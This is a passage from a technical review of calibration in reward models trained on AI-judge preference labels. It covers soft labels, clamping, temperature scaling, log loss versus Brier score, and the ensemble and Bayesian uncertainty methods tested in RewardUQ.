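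Bai and colleagues also tried a feedback model that reasoned step by step before choosing. The model usually stated which answer was better in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Clamping them to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

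These findings have influenced later work, but Bai and colleagues present them as qualitative impressions of which choices made the responses better and more varied. The paper gives no numbers for any of them, so it is unknown how large each effect was or whether it came from better probabilities.

Clamping labels to 40–60% is an odd way to get better probabilities. If nearly every label is close to 0 or 1, clamping turns nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6, which amounts to hard labels with very strong smoothing. A pair on which 95 of 100 people agree then gets a target of 60%, the same as a near tie, and that target is 35 percentage points too low.

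Another explanation is that clamping shrinks the rewards. Bai and colleagues kept the same reinforcement-learning settings for all their runs, so smaller margins would have had the same effect as a heavier KL penalty. The clamp also applied only to the harmlessness labels, so it would have reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Either change would make the assistant less extreme, which fits their observation that too much training made it overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurances to most replies. Rescaling the rewards from clamped and unclamped labels to the same spread before reinforcement learning would separate the two explanations.

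### Are soft labels from an AI judge naturally soft?

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the reward model on soft labels by default. Their labeler was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, and it compared pairs of responses from public datasets of summaries and of helpful and harmless dialogue. The prompt described the task, showed both responses and ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". They computed the soft label from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "1" and "2". For labels with reasoning, they had the model write an explanation, added it to the prompt, and then read the probabilities of the same two tokens.

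They did this in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.65 when it comes second, the label is 0.8. A judge that gives 0.99 to whichever answer comes first produces a label of 0.5. That target is harmless, but it reflects the judge's position bias and may be unrelated to how evenly people would split between the two answers.

Lee and colleagues did not compare soft labels with hard ones. They rounded each label to 0 or 1 and measured only accuracy, so labels of 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same. A prompt can score better on this test while damaging calibration. With their short prompt, reasoning raised agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, but Bai and colleagues observed that reasoning also pushes the probabilities to the extremes. Averaging over several sampled explanations would soften the labels again, but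 Lee and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy, whereas Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five. Neither team reported how averaging affected calibration.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that AI feedback supplies soft labels "naturally", because a developer can prompt the judge for a confidence score. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this. A developer can always get a score this way, but Liu and colleagues list the judge's overconfidence among the faults that can distort the training objective.

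The available evidence suggests that the soft labels are often nearly hard. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) relabeled the standard summary, helpfulness and harmlessness datasets with another version of PaLM 2 Large and the same method, including the average over both orders. The resulting labels were concentrated between 0.95 and 1.

If those labels were calibrated to human choices, the judge would agree with people on at least 95% of such pairs. Lee and colleagues' best prompts reached 78% agreement for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness, and the summary figure covers only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. The two projects used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 17 to 26 points is too large for differences in wording to explain. A label of 0.95 corresponds to a margin of 2.94,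 while 70% agreement supports a margin of about 0.85.

Judges' stated confidence, which Hahami and colleagues propose asking for, can also be miscalibrated. The six judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested on Arena data had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.20 when they stated their confidence.

Labels become softer when the answers are closer in quality. The geometric-averaging project built harder pairs by pairing the preferred answers in each dataset with new ones from PaLM 2 Large, and did the same for a collection of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a movie. Many more labels then fell between 0.7 and 0.9. The project did not examine whether a label of 0.8 on these pairs matched people's choices 80% of the time.

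### Soft targets from ratings

Many judges rate each answer separately instead of comparing the two. Kim and colleagues turn the gap between the ratings into a target with σ(γ × gap) (see the theory section), and they ran the most direct comparison with other label formats. They trained every model from the same 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, using GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, DPO with hard labels scored 7.40 and the rating-based targets scored 7.53. Label smoothing of either 0.1 or 0.2 lowered the score to 7.12.

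Uniform smoothing did worse than no smoothing, while targets that varied from pair to pair did slightly better. Their gain of 0.13 may be chance, since a small change to the data moved the benchmark by more than that. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs with equal ratings and trained on the rest with hard labels, the score fell by 0.47, from 7.40 to 6.93. The gain was larger on Reddit data, where the targets came from people's upvotes and downvotes and the score was 7.23, against 6.49 for hard labels.

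They also trained separate reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 63.6% to 65.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model gained 5.3 points on difficult chat questions but lost 6.1 on reasoning. When these reward models chose the best of n answers, MT-Bench scores kept rising with n under rating-based targets. Under hard labels, the scores peaked at n = 64 and, for the smaller model, had dropped slightly by n = 256, which is consistent with overoptimization.

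Kim and colleagues measured the calibration of policies trained with DPO, whose log-probabilities imply a preference probability for each pair. They used the part of RewardBench drawn from older human preference datasets. This makes their test unusually relevant, because GPT-4 supplied the training labels and people supplied most of the reference labels. The model trained on rating-based targets had a much lower ECE than the one trained on hard labels, which was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

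Part of that improvement comes from better ranking. The hard-label policy picked the preferred answer on 58.3% of these pairs, and the soft-label policy did so on 67.7%. If both had an average confidence of 75%, this difference in accuracy alone would make their calibration differ by about 9 points. The result shows that soft targets produced a policy with more accurate probabilities for human preferences. It does not show that γ had the right value, because Kim and colleagues chose it by validation accuracy.

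### When the better preference model writes worse text

Good probabilities and good text can pull apart. The geometric-averaging project compared three ways to train a policy on PaLM 2's labels. One was ordinary DPO, with each soft label rounded to a winner. The second used the soft labels in the cross-entropy loss given above. The third, which the project introduced, changes the DPO loss to

−log σ((2q − 1) × h),

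where h is DPO's margin of A over B. A pair with q = 0.5 then has no effect, and a pair with q = 1 counts as it does in ordinary DPO. For every q between them, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so the best margin is infinite again. The soft label decides how strongly a pair pulls on the policy. It is no longer a probability for the policy to match.

On the everyday plans, the policy trained with cross-entropy on soft labels beat GPT-4's plans 36% of the time, compared with 66% for hard labels and 72% for the new loss. The win rates were much closer on helpful dialogue, at 16%, 16% and 20% respectively. Yet the cross-entropy policy was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans the labeler would prefer. The hard-label policy was 94% accurate on pairs like those in its training data, but 62 to 66% accurate on pairs that included plans from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

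The project explains this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The training data cluster around two of them, one of which has a low reward. Cross-entropy on soft labels recovers the preferences accurately, but the policy is proportional to the data distribution times e^r. When the rewards are moderate in size, the most probable answer is still near the low-reward cluster, so a chatbot that always writes its most probable answer will write a poor one. Inflated margins happen to fix this by outweighing the data.

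This is a problem for DPO, in which the preference model and the policy are the same network. A developer with a separate reward model can keep that model's margins calibrated and reduce τ until the policy moves far enough. The win rates should also be read with some caution, because PaLM 2 Large both labeled the training pairs and judged the results.

### Temperature scaling

If the judge's labels are too confident by a consistent factor, one number can correct them. The recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the judge's logit by a temperature T and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data with human judgments:

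q′ = σ(logit(q) / T).

Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies in the same way, using the gold model's probabilities instead of human judgments. A T above 1 moves every probability toward 50% but never past it, so the winners and the judge's accuracy stay the same. The ranking of pairs by confidence doesn't change either.

Suppose a judge gives 0.95 on pairs where people agree with it 70% of the time. Then T = 2.94 / 0.85, or about 3.5. The invented example below applies this T to three pairs, with a judge whose logits are always 3.5 times people's. Each entry is the training target for A.

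| People who prefer A | Hard | Smoothed to 0.9 | Soft | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% | Soft, T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 90% | 67% | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| 70% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 95% | 100% | 90% | 99.997% | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Average error (points) | 27 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 17 | 0 |

The zero is built into the example, since this judge's only fault is its scale. In the other columns, the results depend heavily on the pairs. Clamping to 40–60% comes closest among the uncorrected formats when people are nearly tied, but it is by far the worst on the clear case. It would therefore look good on a dataset made up mostly of near-ties, which may be part of what Bai and colleagues saw.

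The same correction can apply to ratings. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses the formula of Kim and colleagues, but fits its one constant to human comparisons, separately for each judge and dataset. The judge scores each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two score gaps. The resulting probabilities were approximately calibrated to human choices for most combinations of judge and dataset. The fit left out human ties, so it provides little evidence about the closest pairs, though the method gives them soft targets too. Using score gaps also avoids conflicts between a judge's scores and its verdicts. In 11.6% of the comparisons with a clear verdict, the judge gave the lower score to the answer it named as winner.

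Estimating T takes a fair number of human votes. In the example with labels of 0.95, a sample of 100 votes with 70% agreement is compatible with a true agreement rate of 61 to 79%, and so with a T of 2.2 to 6.6. With 1,000 votes, the range for T narrows to 3.0 to 4.1.

A temperature that works for one kind of question may fail for another. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests an AI judge, called a decision model, that estimates whether an answer or a step in a solution is correct. Calibration with 100 labels reduced the decision model's ECE on steps from 0.073 to 0.011. A correction fitted on math problems lowered its ECE in all four other domains tested. The same procedure worsened the calibration of a judge that relied on ordinary token probabilities in all four. These tests concern correctness, and preferences may transfer differently, but the results are a reason to collect human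 votes in each domain where the labels will be used.

Temperature scaling also fails when confidence needs to drop from above 50% to below it. Wang and colleagues rescaled GPT-5-nano's stated confidence in its ratings of texts, using 1,000 labeled examples per dataset. Temperature scaling cut the average ECE only from 0.403 to 0.251, while Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the logit as well as multiplying it, cut it to 0.023. This is probably because the ratings were right much less than half the time. The problem doesn't arise when a judge chooses between two answers, because its probability for its own choice is always at least 50% and any judge that beats guessing is right more than half the time.

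### Log loss or Brier score

The log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not, since a constant forecast can have an ECE of zero, so *Calibrated Decision Rewards* compares methods by proper scores. On a benchmark where each item is a single answer to grade, the decision model scored better without any calibration labels than two alternatives that had 1,600. On preference pairs, a conventional reward model trained on 26 million such pairs did better than the decision model.

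Log loss penalizes extreme forecasts more heavily than the Brier score does. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 90% raises the expected log loss by 0.15 above its minimum, and a forecast of 99% raises it by 0.78. The corresponding increases in Brier score are 0.04 and 0.08. Log loss is therefore more sensitive to a judge that is nearly certain and often wrong, but a few such errors can also dominate the fit.

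Hard labels erase the difference between preferences of 0.51 and 0.99, whether the loss is cross-entropy or the Brier score. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Brier score for training reward models, arguing that it preserves this difference while the Bradley-Terry loss maps both preferences to the same hard label. But cross-entropy with soft targets also preserves it, and both losses reach their minimum at the same margins, 0.04 and 4.6 respectively. With a hard label, the Brier score (σ(m) − 1)² keeps falling as the margin m grows, as the log loss does.

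The Brier score does slow the growth. Its slope is

2(σ(m) − q) × σ(m)(1 − σ(m)),

and the last two factors shrink quickly at large margins. For a single margin that starts at 0 and has a hard label, 1,000 units of training time bring the margin to 4.1 under the Brier score, compared with 6.9 under the log loss. The implied probabilities are 98.4% and 99.9%, and if people split 70 to 30, both are far off. The small slope has a cost too. A reward model that ranks a pair the wrong way round by 5 gets a correction of 0.013 from the Brier score and 0.99 from the log loss, so it may hardly learn from its most confident mistakes. With AI labels this cuts both ways, since some of those "mistakes" will be errors by the judge.

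### Distilling a judge's probabilities into another model

Training a reward model on soft labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies this idea to judges. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares two answers in several independent runs, giving a short reason each time. The share of its votes for an answer is the target probability. The student, also a language model, learns to state a probability, either directly from these shares or through reinforcement learning with the Brier score or log score as its reward. Both scores are strictly proper, so even one vote per pair leads to the right probability in expectation.

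The correct probability here is the vote share of Gemini, the teacher, which may be ten to zero on a pair that divides people evenly. For evaluation, Gemini voted ten times on each of 1,000 prompts, which gives only a coarse estimate of that share. When the true share is 70%, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues tested a distilled model against human ratings of single texts rather than preferences. GPT-5-nano gave each text a score and a confidence. The researchers sorted the scores into ten or eleven classes, assigned that confidence to the chosen class, and divided the remaining probability equally among the others. BERT, a much smaller model, learned to predict these distributions. Averaged over nine sets of ratings, the ECE fell from about 0.40 for GPT-5-nano to 0.23 for BERT, and the Brier score fell from 0.376 to 0.248.

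BERT probably did better than its teacher because it could not predict exactly which texts would get a high stated confidence. It therefore spread its probability more widely, and any such spreading helps when the teacher is overconfident. The result is modest by Brier score, since a forecast of 50% for everything would score 0.25. Platt scaling, which did use human labels, brought GPT-5-nano's own confidence to an ECE of 0.023 and a Brier score of 0.161.

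## Calibration tests of ensembles and Bayesian reward models on AI-labeled data

Better labels can correct a reward model's probabilities, but a prediction of 70% looks the same whether it is based on thousands of similar training pairs or none. To distinguish these cases, a reward model has to return an interval with each reward. *RewardUQ*, the comparison from ETH Zurich, tests four ways of producing these intervals. Its main training set derives mostly from AI-labeled data.

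### From a reward to an interval

All four methods start from a pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and response into an embedding z. They return a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval for the reward is

r ± βu,

where β is a constant that the researcher sets. For a pair of responses, the highest plausible probability that A wins combines the top of A's interval with the bottom of B's:

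upper bound = σ([r(A) + βu(A)] − [r(B) − βu(B)]).

The lower bound uses the opposite ends.

The simplest of the four is an ensemble of small heads. The language model stays frozen, and 20 small neural networks, each with two layers of 128 units, take the same embedding and output a reward. The mean of the 20 rewards is r, and their standard deviation is u. As in the ensemble of Dwaracherla and colleagues, a term in the loss keeps each head near its own random starting weights so that the heads stay different. The language model uses by far the most compute, but it runs only once per response.

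The invented example below shows how constant offsets between heads, which do not affect the loss, distort the intervals. The centered columns show each head's rewards after shifting them so that A and B average zero.

| Head | A, raw | B, raw | Margin | A, centered | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
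| 4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 2.03 | 2.16 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

All four heads prefer A, and the average margin is 1. With β = 2, the raw rewards give a probability between 0.06% and 99.99% that A wins, a range so wide that it provides almost no information. The centered rewards give 49% to 88%. After centering, A's reward rises by the same amount as B's falls, so their standard deviations add up to the margin's standard deviation. Without centering, the sum is usually larger.

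*RewardUQ* centers rewards during training by penalizing the square of r(winner) + r(loser). It calls this step crucial and often overlooked. Yet in its own hyperparameter search, the best penalty weight was zero for three of the ten language models, so the heads' reward levels may not always drift far apart during a single pass over the data. A developer who only compares pairs could skip centering and use the standard deviation of the margins across heads. Each head's reward level does matter for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with an uncertainty penalty, because both need an uncertainty for each answer.

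Reward models in real ensembles differ by more than constant offsets. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten linear heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using about 50,000 pairs from a mix of datasets that included UltraFeedback and the human-labeled HH-RLHF. On four sets of test pairs, the variance of the ten rewards for the same preferred answer averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of over 2. The heads also disagreed substantially about the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, which a constant offset cannot cause.

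They conclude that the heads learned different preferences, but some heads may have learned the same preferences on a larger scale. If one head's margins are all twice another's, the two rank every pair identically and still show a large variance. Consistent labels make this more likely, because they leave the scale of the margins to the training settings. The ten heads were also trained for only half a pass over the data. For linear heads on a frozen model, the loss has no separate local minima, so longer training would bring the heads closer together wherever the data constrain them. Part of the measured variance therefore probably comes from the random starting weights.

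### Adapters, dropout and a Bayesian head

Heads on a frozen model share one embedding, so if it lacks the information needed to tell two answers apart, all the heads are affected. An ensemble of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters avoids this by changing the language model itself. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix in place and adds the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices for a rank-16 addition have only 131,000 in total. *RewardUQ* trains eight such adapters, each with its own linear head, using the same loss as for the small heads. The rewards and their standard deviation come from eight slightly different language models, so scoring each response takes eight runs.

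**Dropout at inference** gets its variety from a single model. During training, dropout sets a random share of the embedding to zero, so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one part of it. Developers normally switch it off afterwards. Here it stays on, and the researcher scores each response under 20 random patterns of zeros. *RewardUQ* applies this to a policy trained with DPO, whose reward is

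r = λ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The prompt term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The best settings found in the search for this method used dropout to remove 5 or 10% of the embedding. That percentage directly affects the spread of the rewards, so the interval depends partly on a number the researcher chose. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites earlier findings that dropout approximates the true posterior poorly.

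The Bayesian linear head has a single set of weights θ with a normal posterior from the Laplace approximation (see the theory section), and u is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Hahami and colleagues note that it takes little compute, since it needs only one run of the language model and one matrix multiplication, whose compute grows with the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the matrix has about 4.2 million entries. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the labels do not affect u, as the theory section showed, but they can in the other three methods.

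Zhou and Biyik extend the Bayesian approach beyond the last layer. They find the few directions in which a neural network's weights moved most during early training, and keep a normal distribution over positions along those directions only. An extended Kalman filter updates the distribution after each new label. They report calibration at least as good as that of four common alternatives, including ensembles and dropout, but the tasks were simulated control problems. The filter also requires the amount of label noise to be set in advance, so someone using it with an AI labeler would have to choose between the labeler's noise level and that of people.

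### Training data and label sources

*RewardUQ* trains its models on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork set (about 77,000), and the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model (about 273,000). It presents the problem as one of limited human feedback and does not report who labeled any of the datasets.

GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) lists it among the datasets in which both the responses and the rankings are synthetic. The UltraFeedback runs therefore test uncertainty methods on AI labels, even though the paper reporting them does not describe them that way. The Skywork and Tulu 3 sets are harder to classify. The Tulu 3 set is published as a "preference mixture", which can contain labels from several sources. Runs on these two sets show whether the findings hold for other data, but they should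 not be counted as two more tests on AI labels.

Half of the comparison starts from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other half starts from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained these as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs curated by people and AI systems together. That is over 400 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback contains, so UltraFeedback is a small addition to their preference data.

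(The LoRA ensemble and the dropout method need more computation, and *RewardUQ* tests them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.)

### How to grade an interval

ECE applies to the predicted probability alone. For the bounds, *RewardUQ* introduces an expected bound calibration error (EBCE). It sorts pairs into bins by their lower bound and checks that A wins at least as often as the bound claims:

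EBCE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0).

If the lower bounds in a bin average 60%, the bin contributes 5 points when A wins 55% of the time and nothing when A wins 90% of the time. Upper bounds need no separate measure, because the upper bound on the probability that A beats B is one minus the lower bound on the probability that B beats A.

EBCE penalizes bounds that are too tight but not bounds that are too loose, so intervals from 0 to 100% on every pair would have an EBCE of zero. It also averages over bins, so bounds can be badly wrong for one kind of pair without raising the EBCE if they are loose enough for another kind in the same bin.

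To penalize useless caution, *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With T and F as the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF as the numbers of confident ones among them, the ranking score is

RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT), with α = 0.2.

The score rises when a model is confident and right, and falls when it is confident and wrong. At α = 0, the score would ignore accuracy because it would compare only the shares of right and wrong predictions that are confident. At α = 1, it would be the number of confident right predictions minus the number of confident wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. The chosen α is a compromise between the two.

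Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident in 600 of these and in 50 of its 200 errors. Its score is 600/840 − 50/360, or 0.58. A larger model ranks 850 correctly and is confident in 700 of these and in 45 of its 150 errors. It scores higher, at 0.65, and makes fewer confident errors, but it is confident in 30% of its errors, compared with 25% for the smaller model.

### What the comparison found

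The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, the only training set with well-documented AI labels. The paper therefore recommends neither method.

The starting model affected results more than the choice of method. The small heads and the Bayesian head both use a frozen embedding, and both did much better when it came from a Skywork reward model than from a general-purpose Qwen3 model. When the starting model was general-purpose, the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method outperformed both kinds of head, because they retrain the language model and can adapt its embedding to the task. Most earlier projects started from general-purpose models, so *RewardUQ* suggests that many of them could have gotten better results from the same method with a different starting model.

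This advice is useful, but the gain also depends on the 26 million extra preference comparisons that a Skywork start supplies. The Bayesian head's formula counts only the pairs used to train the head and treats the embedding as fixed and certain. If the earlier labels biased the embedding, for example toward one writing style, the interval does not widen to reflect that bias.

Calibration was similar across methods. For two representative models trained on UltraFeedback, the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the ECE on the test set was below 0.1 and the EBCE was below 0.01. Across all runs, most ECE values stayed below 0.10 and most EBCE values below 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the EBCE rose sharply. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overfitting. That would fit the theory of steady labels, since a richer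 embedding makes it easier for every head to rank all the training pairs correctly and increase its margins, but the paper does not report the margins.

Ranking scores improved less and less as the models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. In its more detailed figures, the number of confident errors fell with size, but more slowly than the number of confident correct predictions rose, much as in the example with 50 and 45 errors. In the calibration diagrams, the smaller models were slightly overconfident on the few pairs where they predicted probabilities far from 50%, and the larger models were not. These figures support a narrower claim about size, which concerns only intervals that separate in favor of the wrong response. They do not show that a larger model's 80% is less trustworthy than a smaller model's.

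Small models also had low ECE partly because their predictions clustered around 50%, where even a useless model scores well.

### How much the settings contributed

The comparison included only models that had passed a calibration test. For each method and starting model, the researchers tried a grid of settings on UltraFeedback, discarded those with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on about 1,000 held-out pairs, and kept the remaining one with the best ranking score. An ECE below 0.1 on new data therefore shows that calibration carried over reasonably well from one dataset to another, but not that these methods are well calibrated when a developer picks the settings by accuracy, as Kim and colleagues did for their soft targets.

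The grids also differed in size. The small heads and the dropout method each had 27 combinations, while the LoRA ensemble and the Bayesian head each had nine, so the first two had three times as many chances to find a good setting.

The multiplier β, which was fixed and not part of the grids, may have mattered more. It was 2 for the small heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If the errors were normally distributed and u were their true standard deviation, the intervals would contain the true reward 95% of the time with β = 2 and 38% of the time with β = 0.5. Narrower intervals overlap less, so more predictions count as confident, both right and wrong. The Bayesian head's lead in most settings might therefore change with another β, and readers cannot separate the quality of u from the effect of β using the scores alone.

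Shen and colleagues trained ordinary reward models, without a calibration screen, on UltraFeedback and other datasets, using older language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report an ECE of 0.183 with the original UltraFeedback labels and 0.086 after reversing a random 30% of the training labels.

Worse labels cut the calibration error by more than half, while accuracy stayed at 93 to 95% of its peak. As the previous section showed, flipping 30% of the labels has the same effect on the loss, on average, as smoothing them to 0.7, so it limits the reward model's confidence.

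Lowering confidence can only help if the original model was overconfident. The plots are consistent with this, since its predictions moved toward 50% as the noise increased. This is the most direct experimental sign that a reward model trained on clean AI labels is overconfident. However, it rests on a single pair of numbers, and random flips also reduce confidence where it was justified.

### What low error on RewardBench means

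The final test in *RewardUQ* uses RewardBench, a public collection of pairs in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The paper computes the metrics for each category separately and then averages them, so overconfidence in one category cannot cancel underconfidence in another, as it could in a single pooled ECE.

Each pair has one answer labeled as better, and the benchmark's makers chose pairs for which that label would be defensible. Two of the chat category's five sources have "easy" in their names. Like all hard labels, these don't show how evenly people would split between the two answers.

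A low ECE on such labels means that when a reward model gives 90%, it picks the marked answer about 90% of the time. Suppose it does so exactly 90% of the time, and that on average 75% of people prefer the marked answer, whether or not the model picked it. A random person then agrees with the model 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, so the model's 90% is exactly right for the benchmark but 20 percentage points too high for people. If people nearly all preferred the marked answers, the two errors would be almost equal, but the benchmark would then contain none of the divided cases where calibration to people is hardest.

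When every pair has a right answer, ECE also depends heavily on accuracy. It cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a model that is always very confident becomes better calibrated just by making fewer mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) illustrates this with reward models that predict probabilities for quality ratings. It groups the ratings into bad, normal and good before calculating ECE, so its ECE values are not comparable with those in *RewardUQ*.

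| Model | Accuracy on RewardBench | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal reward model with a further fine-tuning step | 90.9% | 5.2% |

Accuracy rises by 21 points from the first row to the last, and ECE falls by 22. The paper credits its fine-tuning with preventing overconfidence, and the middle row suggests some improvement beyond accuracy, since ECE is 16 points lower than in the first row while accuracy is only 11 points higher. But the last model could be just as confident as the baseline, with nearly all of its better calibration coming from higher accuracy.

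Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found the same link across many reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version in which the model has to find the best of four answers. They turned the four rewards into probabilities with

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)),

which reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate ones, and the correlation was strong but imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and for instructions with strict formal requirements. Thies and colleagues suggest that in math a tiny slip can make an answer worthless, so that confidence follows correctness less closely.

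Thies and colleagues show theoretically that a model can be calibrated on pairs but miscalibrated about which of several answers is best, which matters for best-of-n sampling. Suppose people rank three answers in all six possible orders equally often. A model gives a probability of one third to the order 1-2-3, one third to its reverse, and one twelfth to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is then the correct 50%, but the model gives answer 2 a 17% chance of coming first, when the true chance is 33%. They also prove that similar gaps can occur for models that give each answer a single score, as reward models do. In their tests on rankings of films and political preferences, separate classifiers for each pair were well calibrated on pairs, but reducing their predictions to one score per item made the calibration poor.

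### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

The cleanest test would be to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and compare their calibration on held-out human votes. No published study seems to have done this, although such a comparison could easily be in the appendix of a paper on another topic. The closest studies measure other things or vary more than the source of the labels.

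Lee and colleagues had human and AI labels for the same examples and trained on both kinds. They measured the accuracy of the AI labels and how often people preferred the resulting policies' answers or judged them harmless. None of these measures depends on the size of a reward margin.

Reward models trained only on human labels have generally been well calibrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the HH-RLHF data, grouped test pairs by reward margin and checked how often people had chosen the higher-scoring answer. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The paper limits the claim to people like its crowdworkers and to margins within the range it tested. Gleave and Irving got a similar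 result for summaries.

Comparing these findings with the ECE of 0.183 from UltraFeedback can't show that AI labels worsen calibration, because the studies used different models and different pairs. Shen and colleagues did train the same language models on several datasets, and they found that predictions moved toward 50% faster under added noise with HH-RLHF than with most other data. They take this as a hint that the human labels in HH-RLHF were noisier to begin with. But the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are also much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair, and close pairs produce uncertain predictions whoever labels them.

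Their accuracy results also do not split by whether people or AI labeled the data. With 30% of labels flipped, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 79% of its peak accuracy on the human-labeled HH-RLHF, 93% on the AI-labeled UltraFeedback, and 95% on a set of human votes from the Arena platform.

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) comes closest to testing an AI-trained reward model against graded human judgments. It drew 500 pairs for each level of human annotators' confidence and plotted the margin between the two rewards in each pair. The plot relates the size of the margin to how sure people were, which a benchmark with only one winner per pair cannot do. However, this tests only correlation, which does not depend on the scale of the margins.

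The Arena data mentioned in the first section, which have both human votes and AI labels, would be enough for the missing experiment. Both reward models need testing against both kinds of held-out label. The table shows the expected results for pairs on which people split 70 to 30 and the judge always picks the majority's choice, assuming the AI-trained model converges to 99% confidence.

| Training labels | Predicted probability | Error against human votes | Error against AI labels |
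|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 0 | 30 points too low |
| AI | 99% | 29 points too high | 1 point too low |

A real result would be less clear-cut, because judges side with the minority on some pairs and label close pairs inconsistently. The researcher would also have to choose which labels to use for tuning the models' settings. Tuning each model on held-out labels from its own source would show what a developer without human data would get. Tuning both on human votes would instead show how much of the gap a few well-chosen settings can close.

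## Tests of reward models that learn a variance

Unlike ensembles and the Bayesian linear head, which estimate a reward's uncertainty indirectly, some reward models output a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. Training fits both to the labels. Because σ is supposed to capture how much preferences vary, it depends heavily on how noisy the labels are.

### From two distributions to one probability

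Suppose that each response's reward is a draw from a normal distribution, and that A wins when its draw is higher than B's. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B², so

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t.

Suppose A's reward has a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and B's has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so A wins with probability Φ(0.52), or 70%. B often gets the higher reward because the two distributions overlap so much. With the same means, halving both standard deviations raises A's probability of winning to 85%, and dividing them by ten raises it to almost 100%.

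Multiplying all four numbers by ten leaves the ratio inside Φ unchanged, so preference pairs alone don't determine the overall scale of the means and standard deviations. A σ of 0.6 in one model can therefore mean the same as a σ of 6 in another. The penalized reward μ − λσ still ranks responses in the same order after such a rescaling, but a fixed uncertainty threshold or KL penalty has a different effect.

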